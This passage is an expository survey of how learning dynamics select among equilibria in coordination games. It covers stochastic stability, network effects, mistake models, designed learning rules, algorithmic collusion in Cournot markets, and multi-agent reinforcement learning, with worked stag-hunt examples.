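Hare is the only stochastically stable equilibrium in each row, but a group that starts with stag will in practice keep hunting stag. The group switches to hare quickly only if it is small and its hunters err often. If hunters err one time in ten, a group of ten stops hunting stag after about 80 seasons on average.

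Kandori, Mailath and Rob knew that selection through independent mistakes can be slow. Weidenholzer (2010) recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*. Many people consider the keyboard inefficient, but it has so many users that independent mistakes would hardly ever lead to its replacement within a reasonable time.

### Neighbours on a ring

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that how long selection takes depends on who meets whom. Suppose the hunters live around a lake and each meets only his two neighbours. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hare, hunting stag yields an average of 2 and hunting hare 2.5. A hunter therefore chooses hare as soon as one neighbour does.

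Suppose two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake. Each has a neighbour who hunts hare, so both continue. The hunters on either side of them switch the next season, then the next two, until everyone around the lake hunts hare. With a mistake rate of 0.01, a given pair errs together about once in 10,000 seasons, but a ring of 100 hunters has 100 such pairs, so some pair does so about every 100 seasons. If we count only these paired mistakes and the time hare takes to spread, hare reaches a given hunter after about 125 seasons on average. On much longer rings the average is about 90 seasons, regardless of the ring's length.

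The hare equilibrium is much harder to leave. A hunter returns to stag only if both neighbours hunt stag, so any two adjacent hare hunters can bring hare back. At least half of the ring would have to make mistakes at once to prevent hare from returning. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, while evolutionary forces may determine it where people meet only a few neighbours.

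Hare spreads slightly less easily on a grid where each hunter has four neighbours. A hunter switches to hare if at least two neighbours hunt it. A square of four hare hunters therefore sustains itself but does not spread without mistakes, because each hunter next to it has only one neighbour in the square. If one of these adjacent hunters switches to hare by mistake, the hunter beside him along the edge has two hare-hunting neighbours and switches too, which adds a row to the square. Further single mistakes can add more rows. Weidenholzer reports that the wait is of order 1/ε² when ε is small, whatever the size of the population.

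### Which networks slow the change

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, asked which property of a network makes the risk-dominant action spread quickly. If people are spread out in space and meet only those within a fixed distance, the difficulty of reaching the risk-dominant equilibrium does not grow with the population. If they have the same number of neighbours chosen at random, the wait can grow exponentially with the population. For the running game, Montanari and Saberi's condition for exponential growth holds whenever each hunter has at least four random neighbours. The number of neighbours therefore does not determine the speed, since change can be fast when the four neighbours are on a grid.

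A compact group on a grid has most of its contacts inside the group, so once its members hunt hare, they give one another a reason to continue. In a random network, almost any small group has many outside contacts who still hunt stag. Adding enough long-distance links to a grid has the same effect. Disease spreads differently, because one infected contact may be enough to pass it on, whereas a hunter switches only if enough of his contacts have switched.

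These models also assume that the hunters stay where they are. Weidenholzer describes a model by Jeffrey Ely in which players choose between two islands as well as between actions. If everyone hunts hare on one island, a single hunter who moves to the empty island and hunts stag attracts all the others, since they can get 4 there instead of 2. Ahmed Anwar's version limits movement. Applied to the running game, it leads to stag hunting on one island and hare hunting on the other if each island can hold more than two-thirds of the hunters. With less room, hunters on both islands end up hunting hare.

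### When the rate of mistakes varies

Even with unlimited time, the count of mistakes determines the outcome only if mistakes are about equally likely everywhere. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped this assumption. Suppose hunters err with probability ε when hare is the best reply, but with probability ε² when stag is. Leaving stag still takes four mistakes, but its probability is now about 210ε⁸. Leaving hare has a probability of about 120ε⁷, as before. The costs, measured by the powers of ε, are 8 and 7, and the odds of stag against hare are about

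120ε⁷ / 210ε⁸ = 4/(7ε).

These odds grow without limit as ε shrinks, so stag is now stochastically stable. At ε = 0.01 the population spends about 98% of its time there.

More generally, let the mistake rate at stag be cεᵃ, with c and a positive. Stag is selected if a is above 7/4 and hare if it is below. If a is exactly 7/4, the odds of stag to hare approach 4/(7c⁴), so a suitable c gives any division of time between the two equilibria. The threshold of 7/4 reflects rounding in a group of ten. In a very large population, leaving hare takes about twice as many mistakes as leaving stag, so stag is selected only if a is above 2.

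Bergin and Lipman proved that for any long-run pattern that could persist without mistakes, including any division of time among the strict equilibria, some set of mistake rates, all approaching zero, leads to that pattern. This holds however mistakes affect play. Rare mistakes therefore select an equilibrium only because of the modeller's assumptions about how their frequency varies.

The theorem depends on some mistake rates falling to zero faster than others. If hunters at stag always erred one-hundredth as often as those at hare, the powers of ε would still be 4 and 7, and hare would be stochastically stable. But at ε = 0.01, one-hundredth of ε equals ε², so the population would again spend about 98% of its time at stag. The limit can therefore misrepresent how people behave at their actual mistake rate.

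The rates could plausibly differ. If mistakes represent experiments, people have little reason to experiment when they already earn the most the game can offer, as at the stag equilibrium. This favours stag. On the other hand, people may take more care to avoid mistakes that would lose them more. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at stag and 2 at hare, so this favours hare. Bergin and Lipman argued that anyone who uses mistakes to select an equilibrium needs a model of why mistakes happen, but they did not choose between such accounts.

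Selection also depends on which mistakes are possible. Weidenholzer reports a criticism by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong based on actions that nobody would take deliberately. Suppose one of the ten hunters can set the meadow on fire, which gives him −30 whatever his partner does. A partner who hunts hare gets −20, and one who hunts stag gets 0. After one fire in a population of hare hunters, the expected payoff is −0.2 from hare and 0 from stag, so everyone switches to stag. Returning to hare takes four mistakes, so stag is stochastically stable.

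Local interaction offers some protection against both criticisms. On a large ring, hare can still spread from two adjacent mistakes, and making those mistakes rarer has the same effect as multiplying the number required by a constant. The number required to leave hare grows with the length of the ring, so on a long enough ring leaving hare is harder than reaching it. A fire also affects only the culprit's two neighbours, and hare soon spreads back from the hunters farther away.

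### Mistakes that depend on their cost

One response to Bergin and Lipman is to derive the mistake rates from the players' incentives. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, assume that a player can reduce his chance of a mistake by making an effort. He makes more effort when more is at stake, so mistakes are rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is therefore selected again. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from assuming that players pay attention to the losses from a mistake, and that the assumption about effort is not essential. A player who instead paid attention to how satisfied he was might make fewer mistakes in the stag equilibrium.

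In log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume studied in the 1990s, a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses. One player at a time reconsiders his action while the others keep theirs. He chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the payoff it would give him against the others' current actions and β is his precision. A higher precision means fewer mistakes. Goeree and Holt's logit equilibrium uses the same response rule, with 1/μ in place of β.

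With a precision of 3, a hunter whose partner hunts stag chooses hare 4.7% of the time. If his partner hunts hare, he chooses stag only 0.25% of the time. The mistake rate at hare is roughly the square of the rate at stag, which is the reverse of the assumption that led to stag being selected in the earlier example.

If the game has a potential P, the long-run probability of a combination of actions a is

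exp(βP(a)) / Σ exp(βP(a′)),

where the sum is over all combinations. To see why, compare two combinations that differ only in one player's action. The odds that he chooses one action rather than the other are exp(β × the difference in his payoff), and that difference equals the difference in potential. Under the formula, he therefore moves from the first combination to the second as often as from the second to the first, and the probabilities stay constant.

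For two hunters, the potential is 2 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they choose differently. With a precision of 3, the weights are e⁶ ≈ 403 for both hunting hare, e³ ≈ 20 for both hunting stag and 1 for each of the two combinations in which they differ. They both hunt hare about 95% of the time, both hunt stag about 5% of the time and choose differently about 0.5% of the time. As precision increases, the players come to spend almost all their time at the combination with the highest potential.

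Log-linear learning also affects the waiting time. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, found that a large population can switch equilibria quickly without any local interaction if mistakes are infrequent but not extremely rare. Suppose everyone in a very large population starts by hunting stag. Each season, they all choose again using the same rule, based on the previous season's mix. With a precision of 3, 4.7% hunt hare in the first season. This slightly reduces the payoff lost by choosing hare, so 7% do in the second. The share reaches 15% in the tenth season, passes one-half in the seventeenth and reaches 99% in the nineteenth.

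With a precision of 4, only 1.8% hunt hare in the first season, and the share stalls at about 2.4%. The threshold is a precision of about 3.1, where the initial mistake rate is 4.3%. Above that rate, a large population moves steadily towards hare. Below it, the population can leave stag only through an unlikely coincidence, and the wait again grows exponentially with population size. Kreindler and Young give typical waits of 20 to 50 revisions per person when the initial mistake rate is about 5%, similar to those in local models.

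In later work, the shape of the network matters less. *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) showed that, if the new action offers a large enough gain, the waiting time has limits that hold whatever the network's structure and size. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extended this result from networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours to networks of any kind. Both results are consistent with those of Montanari and Saberi, who let the noise approach zero. In that limit, even one mistake takes extremely long to occur, so the wait is very long on every network.

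### Copying successful players

In a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, players copy recently successful actions instead of calculating a best reply, and this can select the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Suppose the ten hunters go out in random pairs each season, and everyone then copies whoever did best. If two hunters in a hare-hunting population choose stag by mistake and are paired with each other, they get 4 each. Nobody else gets more than 2, so all ten hunt stag the next season.

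Leaving stag is harder, because a hare hunter never gets more than 3. If two stag hunters meet, they do best and the others copy them. So at least five hunters must choose hare by mistake, and each must meet one of the remaining stag hunters. Stag is therefore stochastically stable. With a mistake rate of 0.01, the population leaves hare after about 2,000 seasons on average, instead of nearly a trillion.

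The result depends on luck in the matching as well as on imitation. If each hunter met all nine others every season, two stag hunters would average 0.44 and the hare hunters 2.22, so nobody would copy stag. Weidenholzer notes that Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original process can be read as imitation of the action with the higher average payoff. That process selects hare because those averages do not depend on a few lucky meetings.

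### What the mistakes look like in experiments

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, studied people playing on networks in a laboratory. About 96% of choices were best replies to the current situation. People deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, which is consistent with log-linear learning but not with a constant mistake rate. Deviations showed little sign of clustering in time or among neighbours, which supports treating them as independent.

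But the rate of deviation also varied with the payoffs people had received, in ways that suggested trial and error, and some people deviated more than others. Bergin and Lipman had suggested that how often people experiment might depend on how well they are doing, so their objection may still apply. The overall rate of 4% is close to the dividing line between fast and slow selection in the running game, but that line depends on the payoffs, so we can't infer from this rate whether selection would be fast in other games.

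Other experiments cast doubt on the adjustment rule itself. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared a network of tight cliques with a random one. Simulations had suggested that cliques would help people reach the efficient outcome, but the cliques did not help. Participants did not simply choose best replies to their neighbours' last actions, and simulations matched the results once they used the rule participants followed.

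In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by adapting, and the network's structure did not affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant one. Participants' responses to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance. A few mistakes can spread only if the people who see them respond as the model assumes, and these participants apparently did not.

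Some of the noise may come from how people perceive the game. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) varied the range of payoffs from which they drew participants' games. People coordinated more often when the range was narrower, as one would expect if they use limited attention to distinguish the games they are likely to meet. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this kind of noise. If they are right, the mistake rate in a game depends on the other games people have been playing and cannot be calculated from that game's payoffs alone.

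## Learning rules built to select an equilibrium

Bergin and Lipman showed that rare mistakes can lead to almost any equilibrium, depending on how the rate of mistakes varies. This makes behaviour harder to predict, but an engineer who programs the players can use it to choose which equilibrium they reach, by setting how often each player experiments. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) mentions wind-farm control, target assignment and routing as uses for learning rules of this kind.

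Under most of these rules, players explore less when they are doing well, so good outcomes last longer than bad ones. The rules differ in whether a good outcome means a high total payoff or a high payoff for the worst-off player.

### Content and discontent players

In 2014, Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao proposed a rule that requires each player to know only his own actions and payoffs. As *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) describes it, each player is either content or discontent, and remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it gave him. Let payoffs run from 0 to 1, and let ε be a small positive number. Each round works as follows:

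1. A content player repeats his benchmark action, but with probability εᶜ he tries another at random. The constant c is at least the number of players.
2. A discontent player chooses among all his actions at random.
3. A content player stays content if his action and payoff both match his benchmarks.
4. Any other player becomes content with his new action and payoff with probability ε¹⁻ᵘ, where u is the new payoff. Otherwise he is discontent.

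In the running game, dividing the payoffs by 4 gives each hunter 1 when both hunt stag and 1/2 when both hunt hare. Suppose both are content with hare and one tries stag. His payoff falls to 0 and his partner's rises to 3/4, so neither hunter's payoff matches his benchmark. If ε is small, both will probably become discontent and start choosing at random. If they then both hunt hare, each becomes content with probability √ε, so both do with probability ε, but if they both hunt stag, both become content for certain.

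One experiment is enough to upset either equilibrium, but discontent hunters are much more likely to settle on stag than on hare. The share of time they spend hunting hare therefore approaches zero as ε approaches zero. In general, discontent players all settle on an outcome at once with probability ε^(n − W), where n is the number of players and W is their total payoff from that outcome. The rule therefore selects the outcome with the highest total payoff.

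This works only if discontent can spread. If two pairs of hunters live in separate valleys, nothing one pair does can upset the other. Marden, Young and Pao therefore assume that every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

The rule can select an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Suppose again that a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 5 instead of 3. The only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, but the total payoff is highest when both hunt stag, so the rule selects stag. A hunter who tries hare gets 5 at first, but his partner gets nothing and becomes discontent. Once the partner also tries hare, the first hunter's payoff drops to 2. He will then probably become discontent too, and the search starts again.

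Such a gap can also arise in a randomly drawn game. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) reports one with 2,187 combinations of actions and three pure-strategy equilibria, in which the combination with the highest total payoff was not an equilibrium.

### Adding a check for equilibrium

Two years earlier, Bary Pradelski and Young had published a rule that selects only among equilibria. It adds two moods, hopeful and watchful, which according to *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) allow a rule of this kind to identify equilibria. A player who has not changed his action becomes hopeful if his payoff rises and watchful if it falls. In either mood, he waits to see whether the change lasts before revising his benchmarks.

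At an equilibrium, a player who experiments alone finds nothing better and goes back to his old action, so the others' payoffs return to their previous levels before anyone becomes discontent. At any other outcome, some player can find a better action and may adopt it, which changes the others' payoffs permanently.

According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, if the game has at least one pure-strategy equilibrium and the players can affect one another as before, the rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This is stag in the running game, but hare when a lone hare hunter gets 5.

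### Testing beliefs about the other players

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, use the payoff of the worst-off player instead of the total. Each player has a belief about how the others choose, and the learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

1. *Play.* For a whole epoch, each player uses a smooth best reply to his belief, which means that he chooses better actions more often, as in logit equilibrium.
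2. *Test.* At the end of the epoch, each player decides at random whether to test his belief against what the others did.
3. *Replace a rejected belief.* If the test rejects the belief, he draws a new one at random.
4. *Explore.* If the belief passes, he still draws a new one with probability ξ raised to the power f(u). Here ξ is a small positive number, u is the payoff he expects, and f is an increasing function, called his transformation.
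5. *Reply.* He moves to a smooth best reply to his current belief.

Yang and Wu prove that, as ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest transformed payoff. The test rules out everything except approximate equilibria, and exploration selects among them.

The proof uses Young's trees. When all beliefs are accurate, the most likely way to leave an equilibrium is for the player with the lowest transformed payoff to explore. He may draw a new belief that changes his behavior so much that everyone's belief, including his own, becomes wrong. All players can then draw new beliefs and reach any other equilibrium without exploring again. The resistance of leaving an equilibrium is therefore its lowest transformed payoff, wherever the players go next. As a result, the tree with the smallest total resistance is rooted at the equilibrium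 that is hardest to leave.

In the running game, let f(u) = u for both hunters. With ξ = 0.1, a hunter whose belief passes the test explores with probability 1/100 at the hare equilibrium, where he gets 2, and 1/10,000 at the stag equilibrium, where he gets 4. The rule selects stag. It also does so in Yang and Wu's example, a stag hunt with a threshold of 3/4, where hare is risk-dominant by a wider margin.

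The rule does not satisfy best-reply invariance, because it switches to hare if the landowner pays each hunter 3 whenever his partner hunts hare.

In the battle of the sexes, the worse-off player gets 1 at either strict equilibrium and 2/3 at the mixed one. If both players use f(u) = u, the rule excludes the mixed equilibrium but can't choose between the concert and the match. If the football fan instead uses f(u) = u − 0.1, he is slightly more restless, and the tie is broken. At the concert, the lower transformed payoff is his 0.9. At the match, his is 1.9 and the concert-lover's is 1, so the lower is 1. The rule therefore selects the match, which the football fan prefers.

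### A signal of one bit

A little communication gives the designer more freedom in choosing how to measure a good outcome. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) have players try strategies at random and then tell one another only whether they are content. A player who could gain more than a set tolerance by being the only one to switch strategies always signals discontent. Otherwise, the player signals content with probability ξ^(C − u), where C is at least as high as any payoff in the game.

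With ξ = 1/2, C = 4 and a tolerance of zero in the running game, both hunters always signal content when both hunt stag. When both hunt hare, each signals content with probability 1/4, so both do with probability 1/16. When they choose differently, each could gain by switching, so neither signals content. Each hunter counts how often both signalled content while he was hunting stag and while he was hunting hare. The count for stag will be about 16 times as high, and he commits to the action with the higher count.

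With a tolerance of zero, the rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. With a higher tolerance, it can also select outcomes that are only approximate equilibria. In the game where a lone hare hunter gets 5, each hunter could gain 1 by leaving stag, so any tolerance above 1 makes the rule select stag. Replacing each payoff with its logarithm makes the rule maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their total.

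The table compares the rules. Its last column uses the earlier matching game, in which A gives 16 to one player and 1 to the other, and B gives 5 to each.

| Rule | What it maximises | If a lone hare hunter gets 5 | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marden, Young and Pao** | Total payoff over all outcomes | Stag | A |
| **Pradelski and Young** | Total payoff over pure equilibria | Hare | A |
| **Yang and Wu, f(u) = u** | Lowest payoff over equilibria | Hare | B |
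| **Kiremitci and colleagues, payoffs, tolerance above 1** | Total payoff over approximate equilibria | Stag | A |
| **Kiremitci and colleagues, logarithms, zero tolerance** | Product of payoffs over pure equilibria | Hare | B |

The one-bit rule needs a unique best outcome. In the battle of the sexes, the two best outcomes have the same total payoff, so each player's two counts will be about equal, and one player may commit to the concert while the other commits to the match. According to *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), which covers one-shot games, players may end up at an arbitrarily worse outcome when there are several best ones. This problem does not arise if they can see each other's actions.

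### Games that change as people play

In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, the players' actions affect the situation they face next. Zhang and colleagues extend selection rules to such games with a fixed number of stages. Their algorithm has a critic, which estimates what each combination of actions is worth, counting later payoffs. An actor then treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies a selection rule to it.

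Suppose the hunters go out for two seasons, and killing the stag in the first season leaves only hares for the second. If the herd survives, Pradelski and Young's rule leads both to hunt stag in the second season and get 4 each. Otherwise they get 2 each. Adding these amounts to the first season's payoffs gives a new game:

| First season | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 6, 6 | 4, 7 |
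| **Hunt hare** | 7, 4 | 6, 6 |

In the only equilibrium, both hunt hare in the first season, so they get 6 each over the two seasons. Log-linear learning would lead them to hunt hare in both seasons and get 4 each in total.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the learning rules keep their selection properties in stochastic games. With log-linear learning the players maximise the potential if the game has one, and with Pradelski and Young's rule they reach the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

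*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the belief-testing rule to games with no last stage, in which players value later payoffs less. Each player now has a belief about what the others do in each situation. Players may see only noisy signals of the others' actions, but the signals must be informative enough to distinguish one way of playing from another. The rule again selects approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed payoff.

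### What the guarantees require

Most of these results describe the limit as exploration vanishes, and the players may take extremely long to get near it. In Marden, Young and Pao's rule, a content player experiments with probability ε^c in each round, and c must be at least the number of players. With ε = 0.1, each of two content hunters can experiment once in 100 rounds on average, while each member of a group of ten can do so at most once in ten billion. A group of ten that is content with a bad outcome will therefore stay there for about a billion rounds on average.

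Selection is also slow when the equilibria differ only slightly. In the battle of the sexes with the restless football fan, when ξ = 0.01, the players leave the concert only about 1.6 times as often as they leave the match. For them to leave it ten times as often, ξ must be as low as one in ten billion. At that value, a football fan whose belief keeps passing the test leaves the concert only about once in a billion tests.

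Kiremitci and colleagues give a guarantee for a finite number of rounds. The total shortfall from the best equilibrium grows no faster than the logarithm of time, apart from a loss per round that is at most proportional to how often players explore by acting at random. But players have to sample whole strategies, which specify an action for every situation. With two actions and ten situations, each player has 1,024 strategies, and two players have more than a million combinations.

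The results also assume that every player follows the rule. When a lone hare hunter gets 5, a hunter who maximises his own payoff will always hunt hare. A partner who follows Marden, Young and Pao's rule then gets 0 from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare, so he will mostly hunt hare too, and the pair will not reach the efficient outcome.

Rules that select equilibria are less exposed to this because no player can gain by changing only his action, though a player may gain by changing his rule. If the concert-lover responds to the football fan by using f(u) = u − 0.2, the rule selects the concert, which gives the football fan a reason to become even more restless. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that a player can similarly give his own payoff more weight under their rule by using a smaller ξ than the others. These rules are therefore better suited to machines with one owner than to rivals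 who each write their own software.

### Collusion as a selected equilibrium

An equilibrium that is good for the players can be bad for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their result to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In a single-round equilibrium, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, but if only one firm raises its output to 4, it earns 20.

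When the firms meet repeatedly, they can sustain the high price by threatening to retaliate. Suppose each produces 3 until one deviates, after which both produce 4 for two rounds and then return to 3. A firm that deviates gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so deviating is unprofitable if a dollar in the next round is worth more than about 62 cents today.

Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium. But under Wang and Wu's rule, firms explore less when they earn more, so collusion lasts longer than competition without anyone having to tell the firms to maximise their joint profit. In each round, the two firms together earn 4 more than they would under competition, while buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay, is 14 lower.

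The theorem has three main conditions:

- *Patience.* The firms must care enough about future profits for retaliation to deter them.
- *Recall.* They must remember enough past rounds to carry out the retaliation. Longer recall never lowers the minimum profit that the firms expect under their beliefs at the selected outcome, because they can always ignore the extra memory.
- *Monitoring.* Their signals about each other's output must be accurate enough to reveal a deviation without too many false alarms.

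Some combination of outputs must also give every firm more than it earns under competition. Wang and Wu prove that, under these conditions, the parameters of the learning rule can be set so that the lowest profit among the firms in every stochastically stable outcome is above the lowest competitive profit. If the firms are identical, each firm's profit can come as close as one likes to the highest it could earn if all firms produced the same amount, which is 18 in the example.

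Wang and Wu describe collusion under these conditions as inevitable, but this holds only for suitable settings of their rule. The firms must also share a transformation, know how the market works, and coordinate their epochs and restarts, so they would hardly be learning independently. The number of histories to learn about also grows quickly with recall. If two firms each have 13 possible outputs and remember two rounds, there are 28,561 full histories.

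Simulations suggest that collusion can arise with much less coordination. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pricing programs compete using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices, much like the firms in Wang and Wu's proof. Timo Klein found that Q-learning could also sustain collusion when firms took turns setting prices, and Calvano and colleagues later found collusion when the programs had imperfect information about their rivals.

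High prices can also arise without retaliation. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so a threat of later punishment could not deter them. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could still end up close to the monopoly price. When programs also worked out what other prices would have earned, they learned to charge competitive prices.

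## Where deep reinforcement learners settle

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and in multi-agent reinforcement learning several programs learn at the same time in a shared environment. Few of these programs use learning rules with long-run guarantees like those in the previous section. Usually each learner treats the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this treatment is exact only while the others keep their policies fixed, which they don't do if they are learning too.

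### Two gradient learners in the stag hunt

Policy-gradient methods change a learner's policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward fastest. Suppose the two hunters in the running game hunt stag with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The advantage of stag over hare is 3p₂ − 2 for the first hunter and 3p₁ − 2 for the second. If each hunter changes his probability at a rate equal to this advantage, it rises only while the other's probability is above 2/3.

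Adding the two rates gives 3(p₁ + p₂) − 4. The gap between the hunters' probabilities shrinks over time, so both end up hunting stag if the sum of the probabilities starts above 4/3, and hare if it starts below. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, the stag basin is a right triangle with legs of length 2/3 and covers 2/9, or about 22%, of all starts. For a switching threshold t of at least 1/2, the stag basin's area is 2(1 − t)², so the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin.

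The boundary moves if the learners store their policies differently. A neural network usually produces a number θ that can take any value and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−θ). When the probability is near 0 or 1, a change in θ hardly affects it, so a hunter who is almost certain of his action changes his policy slowly. Suppose the first hunter starts with a 0.3 probability of hunting stag and the second with 0.9. If they adjust the probabilities directly, the second hunter's falls faster than the first's rises, and both end up hunting hare. If they adjust θ instead, the first hunter's probability initially rises more than three times as fast as the second's falls, and both end up hunting stag. Adjusting θ enlarges the stag basin to about 30% of all starting points.

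An untrained network often gives every action roughly the same probability. Two hunters who each start with a 1/2 probability of hunting stag learn to hunt hare under either method.

Angeliki Giannou and colleagues proved in 2022 that policy-gradient learners converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it, a result cited by Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. When a game has several stable equilibria, the one the learners reach depends on where they start, so general theory doesn't determine which it will be.

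### Why exploration hides the best joint action

Learners must try different actions to find out how much each one earns, and early in training their partners are doing the same. In the stag hunt, hare does better than stag against a partner who chooses at random, so a hunter learns to prefer hare before his partner has learned anything. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this problem, called relative overgeneralisation, in which learners are drawn to a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more on average when the other player's action is arbitrary.

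The standard example is the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the first player averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. The second player also does best with C, which averages 3.7. Both drift towards C and get 5. Once the second player has settled on C, the first learns that B yields 6. The second then switches to B as well, and both get 7, which is a strict equilibrium. To reach the payoff of 11, one of them would have to try A first, which would lower both their payoffs by 37.

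Garrido-Merchán equates relative overgeneralisation with the selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one, but this is not right in general. It holds in a symmetric two-player stag hunt, because the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a player who chooses between the two actions with equal probability. In the climbing game, each player loses 41 by leaving the A equilibrium for B and 37 by leaving the B equilibrium for A, so A both risk-dominates B and pays more. The learners miss A because they are drawn at the start to C, which is not part of any pure-strategy equilibrium.

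The problem gets worse in larger groups. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version with n players and three actions. Everyone gets n if all choose the first action, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does. When the others choose at random, each of the other two actions, which are safer, earns on average 2ⁿ⁻² times as much as the first. All three actions earn the same with two players, but the safer ones earn twice as much as the first with three and 256 times as much with ten.

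A network's structure can build in the same mistake. Because the number of joint actions grows quickly, some methods estimate the team's reward as a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. If such a method is fitted to the climbing game while both players act at random, the best-fitting sum gives −9.2 for both choosing A and 8.8 for both choosing C, but the true values are 11 and 5. More data of this kind can't correct the estimate, because no sum of separate terms can represent the benefit of choosing A together.

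Several older remedies make learners optimistic. Hysteretic learners adjust more after better-than-expected rewards than after worse ones, lenient learners forgive low rewards early in training, and distributed Q-learners remember only the best result of each action. In the running game, the best result is 4 for stag and 3 for hare, so a hunter who remembers only these will choose stag. But he can't tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. If hares were usually worth very little but occasionally worth 5, he would hunt hare for that rare 5. Garrido-Merchán calls such methods equilibrium-selection devices rather than better ways of learning, and the description fits because they change how much weight the learner gives each outcome.

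### Sharing and randomising rewards

A designer who controls the rewards can make the better equilibrium easier to reach. In 2018, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer studied learners whose rewards also include their partners' rewards. Suppose each hunter receives the average of the two payoffs. Two stag hunters still get 4 each and two hare hunters still get 2 each, but a mismatched pair now gets 1.5 each. The advantage of stag becomes 3p − 1/2, and the switching threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/6. With direct gradient steps, stag's basin grows from 22% to 94% of random starts.

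If only one hunter has the shared reward, the boundary lies at p₁ + p₂ = 5/6, and about 65% of starts lead to stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise found that changing a single learner could make good outcomes more likely, including in games learned from images. This is useful to a designer who controls only one learner, since that learner may also earn more for itself in the long run.

Sharing rewards works so well here because it makes the payoff-dominant equilibrium risk-dominant in any game with two players in identical positions and two actions. Both players receive the same payoff after a mismatch, so a player loses more by leaving the better equilibrium than by leaving the worse one.

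Even a fully shared reward doesn't guarantee a good result. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which both players get K if they match on one action, 0 if they match on the other, and −P if they mismatch. With K = 1 and P = 100, a player gains from choosing the better action only if the other player chooses it with probability above 100/201, just under 1/2, and nearly half of random starts lead to the worse equilibrium. In the climbing game, the players already share every payoff, so reward sharing can't help.

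To make each player's contribution easier to see, engineers often subtract from the team reward what the team would have earned if that player had taken some default action. Garrido-Merchán shows that this leaves every best reply and the potential unchanged, so although it can make learning less noisy, it doesn't make the better equilibrium more attractive.

In 2021, Zhenggang Tang, Chao Yu and colleagues proposed training learners on many versions of a game with random payoffs, trying the resulting policies in the original game, and continuing to train the best ones there. Suppose we redraw the four payoffs of the stag hunt independently from the same range, keeping the game symmetric. In a quarter of the draws, stag is better whatever the partner does, so both hunters learn it. In another quarter, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and half of those runs end at stag.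 A single draw therefore produces two stag hunters with probability 3/8, and ten draws produce at least one such pair with probability 99%. Back in the original game, neither hunter in the pair has a reason to switch to hare.

The random payoffs give the hunters a temporary reason to cooperate, much like a manager's temporary bonus in the minimum-effort game. The method is less certain to work when cooperation requires a long sequence of actions, because few random payoffs may encourage the whole sequence.

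### Assuming that the partner will cooperate

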